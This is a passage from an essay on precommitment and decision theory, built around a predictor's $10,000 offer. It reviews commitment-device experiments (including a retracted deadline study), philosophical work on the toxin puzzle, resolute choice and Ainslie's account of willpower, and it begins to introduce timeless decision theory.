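| What the predictor does | Chance that it pays you once you are bound | Expected result before the fee | Fee must be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees the device and knows you will pay | 100% | $9,900 | $8,900 |
| Is right about 90% of people, bound or not | 90% | $8,910 | $7,910 |
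| Knows nothing of the device and judges you by your character | 10% | $990 | Not worth having |

In the last row, the device leaves you slightly worse off even if it is free. Nine times out of ten, the predictor still expects you to refuse, and the one time it pays you by mistake, the device makes you hand over the $100.

### What makes a device credible

The predictor can't react to a device that doesn't exist yet, unless it can be sure you will set one up. You have good reason to leave a deposit this morning, but not after the $10,000 has arrived, because by then the deposit could only cost you money. A plan to sign the papers this evening is therefore no more credible than a plan to pay the $100.

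A device against a private temptation can work without being widely known, because all the benefit comes from what the person then does. The ropes work even if the Sirens don't know about them, and the smoker's $500 works even if only her friend has heard of it. In the offer, the device must also affect the forecast, because the benefit comes from what the predictor expects you to do. Schelling makes the same point about his house buyer, whose bet is "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it.

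Showing the predictor a receipt for a $150 deposit may not be enough. A forged receipt would be better for you than a real one if the predictor believed it, because you would collect $10,000 and still be free to keep the $100, so a sensible predictor would check. This is why Schelling's buyer has his bet "duly recorded and certified". He makes his claim true instead of lying because true claims are easier to prove.

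A device also has to be hard to undo, and Schelling noticed in his own example that deposits can fail this test. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to call off the bet, threatening otherwise to sell for $16,000, in which case the third party would win nothing. You could do the same with your friend. If you pay the predictor tomorrow, the friend has to return the $150 and makes nothing. If you instead pay the friend $30 to cancel the deal, the friend gains $30, you save $70, and the predictor doesn't get its $100. A predictor that foresees this won't pay you today.

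Schelling suggests betting with so many people that nobody could round them all up, or using a firm whose business depends on never renegotiating. The offer allows something simpler, which is to leave the deposit with the predictor. The house buyer must not let the seller release him, because the seller would do so at once and ask for more money. But the predictor would lose $100 by releasing you, so it has no reason to. (If it is willing to hold deposits, it might as well give you $9,900 and save everyone the trouble.)

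Finally, whoever holds the deposit must be able to tell whether you kept your side of the bargain. It is easy to check whether you handed over $100 but harder to check how somebody voted in a voting booth, and Schelling remarks that anyone buying votes may have to pay according to who wins the election.

He thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way to bind themselves. If they had one, the $10,000 offer would pose no puzzle, because people could commit to paying later, as borrowers do with a mortgage.

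### Deadlines and a retracted study

Most experiments on commitment devices concern private temptations, such as putting off work, spending savings or smoking. They test both whether people want to bind themselves and whether doing so helps.

For over twenty years, the best-known evidence on how binding devices work and whether people use them was Ariely and Wertenbroch's *Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance* (2002). The paper can no longer count as evidence, because *Psychological Science* retracted it on September 2, 2026, after other researchers found signs that someone had tampered with the data (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026).

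Ariely and Wertenbroch's paper described two main studies. In one, 99 professionals on a course at MIT each wrote three short papers. One class had evenly spaced deadlines and members of the other chose their own, with a 1 per cent penalty for each day late. In the second study, 60 students proofread three texts, each containing 100 planted errors, for 10 cents an error minus $1 for each day late. Some had weekly deadlines, some chose their own, and some had a single deadline at the end of three weeks. The paper reported that people willingly set themselves deadlines with penalties and did better with them than with only a final deadline, but did best when someone else spaced the deadlines evenly.

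Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2026) report in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)* that 18 of the 20 students in the single-deadline group of the proofreading data had a "twin" who had found exactly the same number of errors in each of the three texts. The twins' ID numbers were always ten apart. In *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)*, they worked out the rule behind the grades on the MIT course. The rule matched the grade of every student with imposed deadlines, but it failed to match the grades of 13 of the 49 students who chose their own, and 12 of those 13 differences favoured the original paper's hypothesis. Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, found the evidence convincing and asked the journal to retract the paper.

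*Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance”* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the proofreading study with 124 participants and doubled the payments and fines. About nine in ten of those who could set themselves binding deadlines did so, on average 11.6, 7.8 and 4.2 days before the final deadline. But the deadlines made no detectable difference to how many errors people found, how late they were or how much they earned. Many participants never finished, and even the group with imposed deadlines, which handed in the most work, submitted only 52 per cent of the texts.

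*Present-bias, procrastination and deadlines in a field experiment* (Bisin and Hyndman, 2020) found strong demand for self-imposed deadlines among students but no rise in the number of tasks they completed. The paper also describes an experiment by Burger, Charness and Lynham (2011), who paid people $95 to log 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60 per cent of those with only a final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40 per cent of those who also had to meet weekly targets.

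The finding that people will choose deadlines has held up in new data, but the finding that deadlines help has not. Deadlines may fail to help because they prevent people from doing the work on a better day. Another possible reason is that some people leave the work until just before each deadline and then find it takes longer than they thought.

### Savings, cigarettes and tedious work

The evidence for locked savings accounts is better. In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a Philippine bank to offer 710 randomly chosen clients an account they could not draw on until they reached a date or an amount they had set themselves. Apart from the lock, it had no advantage over an ordinary account. Of those clients, 202 (28 per cent) opened one. After a year, the savings of everyone offered the account had grown by about 80 per cent relative to a control group's.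 Because the comparison includes clients who declined, the difference can't simply be due to thrifty people choosing to open an account.

*Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (Giné, Karlan and Zinman, 2010) reports a trial of deposits for smokers, also in the Philippines. Smokers who signed up paid money into an account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed and lost it to charity if they failed. Only 11 per cent of the smokers offered the account signed up, but those offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than the control group, and the difference persisted in a surprise test at twelve months. If the offer made no difference to people who declined it, about a quarter of those who signed up quit smoking because of it.

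An experiment on tedious work comes closest to measuring what people will pay to be bound. In *Working Over Time*, Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013) recruited Berkeley students for seven weeks, offered $100 at the end to those who completed everything, and based their main results on 80 of them. The students transcribed blurry Greek letters and played rounds of Tetris, with each task taking a little under a minute. In the first week they divided tasks between weeks two and three. In week two they divided them again, and on average assigned themselves 9 per cent less work for that day than they had planned.

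In week four the students began a second round, in which they could choose which plan was more likely to count. Normally the experimenters followed the earlier plan with a probability of 10 per cent and the later one with 90 per cent. A student could reverse these odds to make it hard to back out of the earlier plan. When reversing them was free, 47 of the 80 students (59 per cent) did so. When it cost 25 cents, 91 per cent preferred to stay flexible. But 90 per cent chose to be bound when staying flexible cost 25 cents.

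Students may have cared about binding themselves and still sensibly refused to pay a quarter for it, because they had little postponement to prevent. Those who chose to be bound had cut an average of only 3.6 tasks from their plans in the earlier round, or about three minutes of Tetris. Augenblick and colleagues are themselves wary of reading much into the prices. The more informative result is that the students who chose to be bound had shown clear present bias in that round, while the others, who had cut 0.9 tasks on average, had shown little. At least some of those who chose to be bound seem to have known that they tended to postpone work.

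Later studies have had mixed results. Royer, Stehr and Sydnor (2015) paid employees of a large American company to use the gym, then offered some of them a chance to stake their own money on continuing. Those offered this chance were still going more often several years later, while payment alone had only a modest lasting effect. Sheridan and colleagues (2019) pooled three weight-loss trials with 409 participants and found that commitments increased short-term weight loss by 1.5 kg, with wide margins of error. In a trial of HIV testing in Malawi, Derksen and colleagues (2025) found that many men who staked money on getting tested lost it because they didn't go.

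A deposit can also be too small. John (2020), in *When Commitment Fails*, offered low-income savers in the Philippines a contract to pay in regular instalments, with a self-chosen penalty for stopping. Of those who signed, 55 per cent defaulted and paid the penalty. The explanation that best fits her data is that they knew they had a problem with self-control but underestimated it, and so chose penalties too weak to hold them. They were like someone who leaves a $60 deposit against a $100 payment. Forfeiting the deposit is still cheaper than paying, so the deposit only adds to the loss.

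### Why few people pay to be bound

When researchers offer people a contract with a real penalty, usually between 10 and 30 per cent accept, and few will pay much for it. Such contracts are rarer still outside experiments. Laibson observes in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* (2015) that very little commitment has appeared in the market without the help of behavioural economists or their students. Even stickK, a company that sells commitment contracts, was created by two economists and a business student they recruited.

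This is awkward for the theory that many people are present-biased and know it, since such people should want commitment devices. Laibson's answer is that even they often have little to gain from them. In his model, a person has a single job to do, such as joining a pension plan with a generous employer contribution, and loses $5 for each day she leaves it undone. The job takes an hour, and the value of that hour to her varies from day to day, with every amount from $0 to $40 equally likely. She learns the day's value before deciding whether to do the job. She is present-biased, with a β of 0.7, and knows it. The day before her first chance to do the job, she can commit to doing it the next day, whatever her hour turns out to be worth.

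If she commits, the job costs her $20 on average. If she doesn't, she will do it on the first day when the hour is worth less than about $14.70, and the chance of that is better than one in three each day. On average she will spend about $7.30 worth of her time and lose $8.60 to delay, or roughly $16 in all. So she is better off not committing, even though she will procrastinate. Someone with no present bias would do the job on the first day when the hour was worth less than $20, at an average total cost of $15. Her lack of self-control therefore costs her only about a dollar, which is the most a device could save her.

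More generally, let L be the daily loss from delay, μ the average cost of doing the job and σ the standard deviation of that cost. A sophisticated agent will accept a free commitment only if

(√3σ − (1 − β)μ)/(2 − β) < L < (√3σ + (1 − β)μ)/β

In the example μ is $20 and σ is about $11.55, so she would bind herself if each day's delay cost between about $10.80 and $37.10. If delay costs less, she does better by waiting for a day when she has time to spare, and if it costs more, she will do the job at once without any device.

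Partial naivety shrinks the range. Suppose her β is still 0.7 but she believes it will be 0.85. She then wants the commitment only if the daily loss is between about $14.80 and $27.10, because she expects to behave better than she will. If she thought she would have no present bias, the range would disappear.

Even a small fee reduces demand for commitment more than naivety does. If the commitment costs $5 to set up, including the nuisance, a fully sophisticated agent will buy it only if the value of her time hardly varies or varies enormously, with a standard deviation of at least $92 for an hour worth $20 on average. Laibson calls commitment "a hothouse flower" in settings like this one. He doesn't claim that every setting is like it, and his model doesn't cover a heavy drinker whose loss of control costs far more than a dollar. He mentions as an exception a study of alcohol in India by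 Schilbach (2015), in which people paid substantial sums to bind themselves.

The offer is also an exception. Flexibility is worth almost nothing there, because paying will cost $100 whatever happens tomorrow, and being bound gains the agent thousands of dollars. Someone who wouldn't pay 25 cents to commit to a schedule of Greek transcription could spend $5,000 on a device that the predictor can see without being inconsistent.

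### What taking up a device reveals

Economists often treat demand for a commitment device as a sign that people know they will be tempted. In Laibson's model, someone who understands herself perfectly may still decide that the lost flexibility isn't worth it, so a lack of demand is weak evidence that people don't foresee temptation. Taking up a device is better evidence, but people have other reasons to do it. A locked account may keep money away from a spouse, and some pension plans that tie up savings also reduce tax. Participants may accept a contract because they think a researcher wants them to, or because they haven't thought about it much.

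Carrera and colleagues (2022), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, tested for this in an experiment with 1,248 members of a gym. They offered some contracts that penalized people for going to the gym too little and others that penalized them for going too often. About half of those who accepted a contract to go more also accepted one to go less, and it is hard to see how both could remedy the same weakness. When the researchers gave some members information that made them more aware of their present bias, demand for the contracts fell. These results don't refute the link that Augenblick and colleagues found between present bias and commitment, but they do mean that high take-up can't be used to measure how many people know themselves well.

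Even in the $10,000 offer, buying a device wouldn't prove that you would otherwise have refused to pay. Suppose you would hand over the $100 without a deposit. A predictor that is right about you 90 per cent of the time will still wrongly predict that you'll refuse one time in ten, so your expected gain is $8,910. If you leave a deposit that the predictor can see, you get $9,900 for certain. You would therefore pay up to $990 for a device that doesn't change what you do tomorrow.

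## Whether an intention alone can bind

Every precommitment device takes at least some effort to set up. It would be simpler just to decide today to pay the $100 tomorrow, but that decision doesn't change tomorrow's payoffs, and tomorrow you can reconsider. The decision could bind you only by giving you a new reason to pay or by keeping you from reconsidering, and philosophers have defended both possibilities.

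### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines an eccentric billionaire who puts in front of you a vial of toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner you have no reason to doubt will check whether you do. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, which will be in your account hours before the time for drinking, and you are free to change your mind once it is there.

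Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars, but the billionaire is paying for the intention to drink, not for drinking. If you plan to form the intention tonight and drop it in the morning, you don't intend to drink. At most, as Kavka puts it, you intend to intend. The contract also forbids hiring a hypnotist, arranging to forget the relevant facts, or signing a legal agreement to give everything you own to your least favourite political party if you don't drink. A promise to yourself would help only if you took pride in never releasing yourself from such promises, and Kavka stipulates that you don't.

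His argument that you will not get the money carries over to the offer step by step.

| | Toxin puzzle | The offer |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | You get $1 million only if you intend at midnight to drink | You get $10,000 only if the predictor foresees that you will pay |
| Timing | By the afternoon the money has arrived or it hasn't, and drinking can't change that | By tomorrow the $10,000 has arrived, and paying can't change that |
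| Reasons | You will have no reason to drink, and a day's illness is a reason not to | You will have no reason to pay, and $100 is a reason not to |
| Intention | Foreseeing this, you can't intend to drink | Foreseeing this, you can't intend to pay |
| Result | The scanner finds no intention, and you get nothing | The predictor foresees a refusal, and you get nothing |

The doubtful step is the one about intention. Kavka thinks an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for the action. If it were a command to yourself, you could simply give it at midnight. An offer of a million dollars for believing that it is raining would give you an excellent reason to want the belief, but no evidence of rain. In the same way, the billionaire's offer gives you an excellent reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Kavka concludes that you cannot form the intention, or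 would at least find it extremely difficult.

The $10,000 offer requires more than the billionaire does in Kavka's toxin puzzle. Someone who sincerely intended to drink the toxin but changed her mind at breakfast would keep both the million dollars and her health. You earn the $10,000 only if your intention to pay lasts until you have handed over the $100.

Philosophers disagree about why the million doesn't help you form the intention. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* discusses a popular diagnosis, that the money is the wrong kind of reason because a reason for intending to do something must also be a reason for doing it. Morauta (2010) argues that some reasons for intending are not reasons for acting. If he is right, the million is a reason to intend to drink, but it still gives you no reason to drink in the afternoon.

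Some people might get the money by being a little irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that many of us would fear bad luck if we took the million without drinking the toxin. Someone with that fear would expect to drink, and so could intend to. In the $10,000 offer, the same superstition would let a person gain $9,900, but it wouldn't help much if they recognized it as a superstition.

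### Resolute choice

The philosopher Edward McClennen thought that a rational agent could carry out such a plan without superstition or a commitment device. A consistent agent's later act must match her plan, and *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules* (McClennen 1993) describes two ways to achieve this. A sophisticated chooser plans around what she expects to do later, whereas a resolute chooser makes a plan and then acts on it. The resolute chooser will drop her plan if she learns something relevant that she hadn't expected, but not merely because the time has come to carry it out.

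To be resolute, an agent has to give up a principle that McClennen calls separability. According to this principle, you should choose at any point in a plan as you would if you faced the same remaining options with no history behind them. Suppose a stranger asks you for $100 in return for nothing, and you refuse. After the predictor has paid you, your remaining options are the same as they were with the stranger, so by separability you should refuse the predictor too. A resolute agent refuses the stranger but pays the predictor, because paying the predictor completes a plan that brought her $10,000.

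A game between two players, Row and Column, illustrates the benefit McClennen sees in resoluteness. Row, who is in the predictor's position, decides whether to trust Column, who is in yours. If Row doesn't, each gets 2. If Row does, Column can cooperate, which gives Row 4 and Column 3, or take advantage, which gives Row less than 2 and Column more than 3 (say, 1 and 4). Row foresees that Column would take advantage and so doesn't trust Column. Each gets 2, although both would prefer the result of trust and cooperation.

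Column could buy a device that forces cooperation. If it costs 0.2, Row gets 4 and Column gets 2.8, which is more than the 2 each would get without it. But if Row could rely on Column to be resolute, Column would get the full 3 without buying the device. McClennen adds that devices also take away freedom and can leave people unable to respond when something goes wrong. For example, Ulysses would have struggled to deal with a mutiny while tied to his mast.

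The advantage of resoluteness depends on whether Row can recognize it. If Row trusts a resolute Column with probability r, Column's average result is 3r + 2(1 − r), or 2 + r, which exceeds 2.8 only if r is above 0.8. Recognition also matters in the offer, where even someone who is certain to pay can gain from a device that the predictor can see. McClennen assumes the players are fully rational and know this about each other, so the problem doesn't arise in his case.

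McClennen's main argument is that decision theorists should be consistent. They tell people not to be naive because sophisticated choosers do better. But resolute choosers do better than sophisticated ones, since they keep more money, freedom and flexibility, so the same reasoning should persuade people to be resolute. Column's own way of choosing keeps Column from getting 3, and McClennen thinks it would be paradoxical to call that way of choosing fully rational. He doesn't want earlier selves to tyrannize over later ones, and he defends only plans that leave each of an agent's successive selves better off. The offer qualifies, because tomorrow's self would rather have $9,900 after paying than never have received the money.

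The parallel with naive choosers isn't exact, however. A naive person who becomes sophisticated can act on her new foresight at once, and doing so serves her preferences at that moment. A resolute person benefited yesterday from being resolute, but when she decides today whether to hand over the $100, paying leaves her poorer than refusing would.

A separable chooser denies that an intention alone can bind. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz argues that you directly control only what you do at the present choice point. He thinks you should do as well as you can in your current situation and treat your future acts much as you would treat another person's. Tomorrow, you will be unable to change either today's plan or the predictor's forecast, so you will be deciding only whether to keep the $100. In another post, Schwarz considers the appealing idea that if a plan is rational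 to choose, it must be rational to carry out, and notes that some forms of CDT violate it. An agent who looks only forward can accept this violation. She can agree that the plan to pay is the best plan but deny that she will be choosing between plans tomorrow.

In the 1990s, Wlodek Rabinowicz proposed an intermediate position he called wise choice. He developed it for agents who break the independence axiom, like the person who pays two pennies to flip Yudkowsky's switch back and forth. A wise chooser looks ahead and reasons backward, as a sophisticated chooser does, but also considers how her own resolutions can affect what she will later do. This seems a sensible description of people who can keep some resolutions and not others. It leaves open whether a rational person could expect to keep a resolution to pay the predictor.

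### Gauthier on plans worth adopting

David Gauthier replied to Kavka that drinking the toxin is rational. *Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts the argument from a story about two farmers, adapted from Hume. Gauthier's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested both crops together. But Gauthier is about to sell his farm and retire to Florida, he doesn't care about his neighbour, and once his own crops are in he will gain nothing by helping. The neighbour knows all this and can tell when Gauthier is insincere, so each harvests alone.

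Gauthier thinks a farmer who ends up in this position has "got his reasons wrong". The farmer wants his life to go as well as possible, but he makes it go worse by considering only the consequences of each act as it comes up. Gauthier proposes judging a way of deliberating by all the effects of using it, including both the acts it recommends and the acts it makes possible. A farmer whose way of deliberating leads him to keep sincere assurances can give them, and so gets help with his harvest. Gauthier argues that if this is the best way to deliberate, the acts it recommends are rational, even when something else would turn out better from that point on.

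Gauthier imagines that before midnight someone straps you to a couch and puts a tube in your mouth, and a time lock releases the toxin in the morning. If this were the only way to convince the billionaire, he argues, you would surely accept a wretched night and a day's illness for a million dollars. It must then be even better to decide to drink the toxin and sleep in your own bed. An objector will say that deciding to drink may be rational, if you can do it, but drinking is not. Gauthier replies that this asks a rational agent to outwit her own rationality. He thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin."

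Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, describes how such an agent might reason the night before. She can intend to do what is best for her tomorrow afternoon and get neither the illness nor the million, or intend not to and get both. The second intention is worth far more. Kavka could accept this calculation, since it concerns only which intention would benefit her more. Wapner (2024), in *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, built a mathematical model of the problem and concluded that the action it recommended was irrational, which made the model useless to a rational player.

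Gauthier once held a stronger view, that it is rational to carry out any plan that was rational to adopt, as long as circumstances are as one expected. This covered threats as well as assurances, and he used it to defend deterrence. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, applies the view to a case in which two people on a desert island can see each other's dispositions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other, who protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats, which is the best disposition for him to acquire. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first person threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On the stronger view, it is rational for the second person to keep the coconut and die.

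Gauthier once accepted this conclusion, as Parfit notes, but he later gave it up, and by 1994 he held that carrying out a plan is rational only if it leaves you better off than you would have been without any such plan. Assurances usually pass this test, because you have to keep one only after it has brought you what you wanted. Threats usually fail it, as Gauthier shows with the example of a lane whose upkeep he shares with a neighbour. The neighbour now wants to stop contributing, and Gauthier threatens to let the lane go to ruin if he does. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves Gauthier with no lane, whereas without the threat he would have kept it up alone.

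The offer passes the test because paying leaves you with $9,900, whereas without a plan to pay you would have had nothing. A single round of counterfactual mugging fails because, once the coin has come up tails, paying leaves you $100 worse off than if you had never had the plan. Gauthier's revised view therefore treats the two cases differently, even though planning to pay was the best plan at the start in both.

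The revision can prevent a worthwhile exchange, as he illustrates with another harvest. There is an 80 per cent chance that exchanging help will be worth 8 to him and a 20 per cent chance that it will be worth nothing, while harvesting alone is worth 5. The exchange is worth 6.4 on average, so he would like to assure his neighbour that he will return the help whatever happens. But if his luck is bad, he will be worse off for having given the assurance, and on the revised view he shouldn't keep it. The most he can sincerely promise is to help if his luck is good. That promise is worth 8 to his neighbour, who declines because working alone is worth 9.

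Gauthier recovers some of these gains by letting the agent adopt a policy instead of a single plan. A firm might announce that it will match every price cut by its rivals. Retaliating may lose money in a particular case, but the firm should still do it if it does better with the policy than it would have without one. A policy of paying Omega over many tosses would also be justified, since the winnings on heads would soon outweigh the payments on tails. But no policy could justify a threat if carrying it out would be a catastrophe that outweighed all the policy's benefits. A rational agent therefore couldn't sincerely make such a threat, even if it would almost certainly work.

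Parfit holds that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. The Stanford encyclopedia retells his story of a man who, while his house is being robbed, swallows a drug that makes him rave. He begs the robber to shoot the children he loves, so the robber can't get anything out of him by threats and has no reason to stay. Taking the drug was rational, but it doesn't follow that the raving is rational too. A critic of Gauthier can likewise say that it may be worth becoming a person who hands over the $100, even though handing it over is a mistake.

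Gauthier replies that a theory of rationality shouldn't defeat the aims of the people who follow it if a better theory is available. But he admits that his own theory sometimes does this too. His rational agent can't make the catastrophic threat that would save her, or give the neighbour the unconditional assurance that would leave her better off on average. He concludes that no account of reasons will make an agent's life go best from every point in time. This concession makes it harder to treat the loss of $10,000 as proof that the forward-looking account is wrong. Gauthier also relies on the fact that paying is better than never having had the plan, but tomorrow you can only choose between $9,900 and $10,000.

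### Plans, regret and the refusal to reconsider

Michael Bratman makes less ambitious claims for intentions. According to the Stanford encyclopedia's account of his work, people are planning creatures, and they can't benefit from plans that they abandon whenever another option looks about as good. They are therefore under some rational pressure to stick to a plan that has nothing wrong with it. The encyclopedia illustrates this with John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God has told to sacrifice his son Isaac. If obeying God and saving Isaac are neither better than one another nor equally good, Abraham could reasonably set out for the mountain and then turn back at the foot of it, having badly damaged his son's trust for nothing. Someone who takes his plans seriously will not end up doing this.

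The usual objection to giving intentions more weight than this is that they can't create reasons out of nothing. If deciding to do something were itself a reason to do it, a man who decided to murder his uncle would then have a reason to murder him. Abraham's plan escapes the objection because he already had good reasons on each side and needed only to choose between them. Your reasons about the $100 aren't balanced in this way, because tomorrow there will be $100 on one side and nothing but the intention itself on the other.

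Bratman's second requirement is to take seriously how you will see things when the plan is over. A woman saving for retirement prefers, each month, to spend the money on one more small treat. If she always does, she will reach old age with no savings and regret it. Bratman thinks this prospect can make it rational for her to resist, though he allows that regret is sometimes misguided. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that she needs a plan. If you are surfing the web with an important memo to write, one more second will never determine whether you finish the memo, so you have to stop at some point when surfing would still be slightly better. They argue that as long as you stop in time, it doesn't matter whether you decided beforehand when to stop.

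Anticipating regret doesn't help with the offer, because someone who keeps the $100 will have $10,000 and nothing to regret, while someone who pays may wish she hadn't. The same is true of the toxin puzzle, where the person who doesn't drink is rich and healthy by the next evening. Gauthier remarks that he and Bratman disagree about how to resolve that puzzle. Bratman has since suggested that when rationality calls for keeping to a plan, the agent may be under rational pressure to change her present preferences rather than act against them. The woman with the treats can do this because she also wants a comfortable retirement, but you want only money, which gives you no reason to give $100 away.

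Richard Holton argues in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009) that an intention gets its strength from the agent's refusal to reconsider it. He calls an intention a resolution when it is meant partly to withstand desires that the agent expects to feel later. People are weak-willed, in his view, when they revise their resolutions too readily. Someone who has resolved to run at six in the morning may sincerely come to believe, when the alarm goes off, that sleep would do her more good. If she reconsiders, she will stay in bed, and given her new belief, that may even be the reasonable choice. Her best hope of running is not to reconsider, and it can be rational to have the habit of not doing so.

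A person with this habit could get the $10,000. She decides today to pay, stops thinking about it, and hands over the $100 when the predictor asks, and the predictor foresees all of this. But the habit is harder to justify here than in the runner's case. A warm bed at six in the morning distorts the runner's judgement, so her decision from the day before is probably the better one. The person deciding whether to pay the $100 need not have her judgement distorted at all. If she reconsiders tomorrow, she will reason from the same facts as today and reach the answer she already knows she would reach.

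Refusing to reconsider may also be mere rigidity. Someone who goes ahead with a picnic in pouring rain because she decided on it last Tuesday is being unreasonable. A sensible person keeps some watch on whether her plan still makes sense, so that she notices when to reconsider it. In the case of the offer, even a brief check shows the agent that she is about to pay $100 for nothing. She could reply that she foresaw exactly this and that nothing has changed. That is a better answer than the picnicker has, because it shows that she isn't overlooking new information, but it doesn't show that the payment does her any good.

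Andreou (2022), in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, begins with a dilemma for all these views. Committing to an option seems redundant if you prefer it and irrational if you don't. She argues that people nevertheless need to commit to options they don't prefer to get some of the benefits of cooperation and self-control. If a rational agent can be resolute, a penalty for changing one's mind may be "a needlessly roundabout route" to those benefits, and only irrationally irresolute people would need commitment devices.

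Andreou examines the argument from not reconsidering and Gauthier's contrast between judging acts and judging ways of deliberating. She suspects that Gauthier's contrast is too simple. What someone is doing at a given moment usually extends beyond that moment, as with writing a book, and acting intentionally already involves accepting some limits on what one will consider. She prefers to contrast judging something as a whole with judging it as it unfolds over time. She suggests that if one judges acts and ways of deliberating in the same way, the verdicts will not conflict.

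Andreou's distinction helps describe the dispute over the $100. Taken as a whole, getting $10,000 and paying $100 is better than any other course of action that an accurate predictor leaves open to you, and so is the way of deliberating that produces it. Judged moment by moment, both look bad tomorrow. McClennen and Gauthier judge the whole, though Gauthier adds a further test, while Schwarz's forward-looking agent judges only what remains. The distinction explains why each side finds the other's verdict so strange, but an agent who already has the $10,000 still needs to know which kind of judgement to act on.

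### Ainslie on willpower

Bermúdez, in *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, observes that decision theorists have mostly asked whether resolute choice is rational and have said little about how anyone manages it. *Pure Hyperbolic Discount Curves Predict "Eyes Open" Self-Control* (Ainslie, 2012) holds that a good theory has to explain how people resist temptation while paying full attention to it. The psychiatrist George Ainslie thinks they do it by seeing each choice as one of a series, which requires no special faculty of will.

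The agent in the earlier example values an amount A, due in D days, at A/(1 + D), and so takes $100 now over $150 tomorrow. Suppose the same choice comes up every second day, and the agent has to choose today for the whole series.

| Number of choices it settles at once | $100 each time | $150 a day later each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| 4 | 167.6 | 156.3 |
| 8 | 202.2 | 203.8 |

When the agent makes all eight choices together, it prefers to wait every time. The $100 due today is still exaggeratedly appealing, but waiting is the better option in each later pair, and these small advantages add up because a hyperbolic curve flattens out, leaving distant rewards with much of their value. Ainslie compares two agents who each value a reward of 10 at 1 when it is ten time units away. For a series of ten such rewards, ten units apart, the exponential discounter's total is about 1.11,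 while the hyperbolic discounter's is 3.08. An exponential discounter who prefers the smaller reward once will also prefer it in a series, since every pair compares in the same way.

Some experiments support this effect of bundling. Ainslie reports that Kris Kirby and Barbarose Guastello (2001) offered students five choices, several days apart, between a smaller sum sooner and a larger sum later. Many more students chose the larger sums when they had to settle all five choices at the start than when they expected to make them one by one. The same happened with slices of pizza. Ainslie and John Monterosso (2003) found that rats, too, waited more often for a larger amount of sugar water when a single choice fixed their next three trials. Neither cultural habits nor a sense of what the experimenter hopes to see can explain the rats' behavior.

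Outside the laboratory, nobody makes people settle eight choices at once. The agent could take the $100 today and resolve to wait on every later occasion, which looks even better than waiting now. Ainslie replies that people predict their own behaviour from what they see themselves do. If she gives in today, she has good evidence that she will give in next time, when she will have the same excuse. Similarly, a smoker who has one cigarette at a party loses some of her confidence that she will refuse the next one. Because the whole series of choices is at stake, she has a reason to refuse that holds up when she thinks about it, even while someone is offering her a cigarette.

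Ainslie describes the result as a self-enforcing contract between successive selves, like that between two traders who stay honest to keep each other's future business. Each self would like the others to show restraint while it indulges. Andreou gives the example of a saver who would prefer her other selves to put money aside for retirement while her present self spends. If today's self sees that its own defection will probably lead the others to defect, it can no longer expect to free-ride. The contract is fragile because it depends on what the person counts as a lapse. A smoker who persuades herself that parties are an exception can smoke at one without expecting this to lead her other selves to defect.

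On this account, an intention could also bind without creating a reason from nothing. The intention defines which choices belong together, and the reason for keeping it comes from the later rewards that a lapse would put in doubt. If the predictor made you the offer every week, with no known end, you could pay for this reason. Refusing would save you $100, but it would also be evidence that you would refuse next week, and if the predictor foresaw that refusal, you would lose $9,900. This would be a bad exchange even if you didn't discount hyperbolically.

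But the predictor makes the offer only once, so refusing to pay tomorrow can't predict later refusals or lose you later payments. Impatience isn't what makes tomorrow's self refuse, either. You might still treat the payment as a test of whether you keep your resolutions in general, and worry that refusing would make it harder to give up smoking. That worry could outweigh the $100, but it would then be an added penalty for refusing, much like losing a deposit you had left with yourself. For the same reason, Kavka excluded people who take pride in keeping promises to themselves. Without such a penalty, you could keep the $100 and still trust yourself to give up smoking, because you would have no reason to think the two were related.

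## Decision theories on which the agent pays without being bound

Tomorrow's agent keeps its $100 because it compares ending up with $9,900 to ending up with $10,000. A deposit changes those amounts, and a resolute chooser carries out her plan despite them. Some decision theories instead change which outcomes the agent compares. On these theories, an agent considering refusal must suppose that the predictor foresaw it and never paid. The agent therefore judges refusing to be much worse than paying, even when it already has the $10,000, and hands over the $100 without an earlier self having to force it.

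### From timeless to functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a person making a decision and a predictor with an accurate model of that person to two calculators doing the same sum. Suppose two calculators on opposite sides of the world both add 6288 and 1048. If they work properly, both will show 7336. Neither influences the other, yet it would be a mistake to imagine one, still working properly, showing 3159 while the other shows 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares say that both displays "subjunctively depend" on the same function. If both calculators happen to be pink, however, that is only a coincidence, and painting one green wouldn't change the other.

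Yudkowsky was already working on a theory of this kind, timeless decision theory (TDT), when Wei Dai proposed another in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Yudkowsky responded with a summary of TDT, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009). The one-sentence version is to choose as though you controlled the output of the abstract computation you are carrying out. TDT adds a node for that output to an ordinary causal diagram. In a diagram of the offer, arrows run from this node to both the predictor's forecast and what you do tomorrow, so changing the node changes both.

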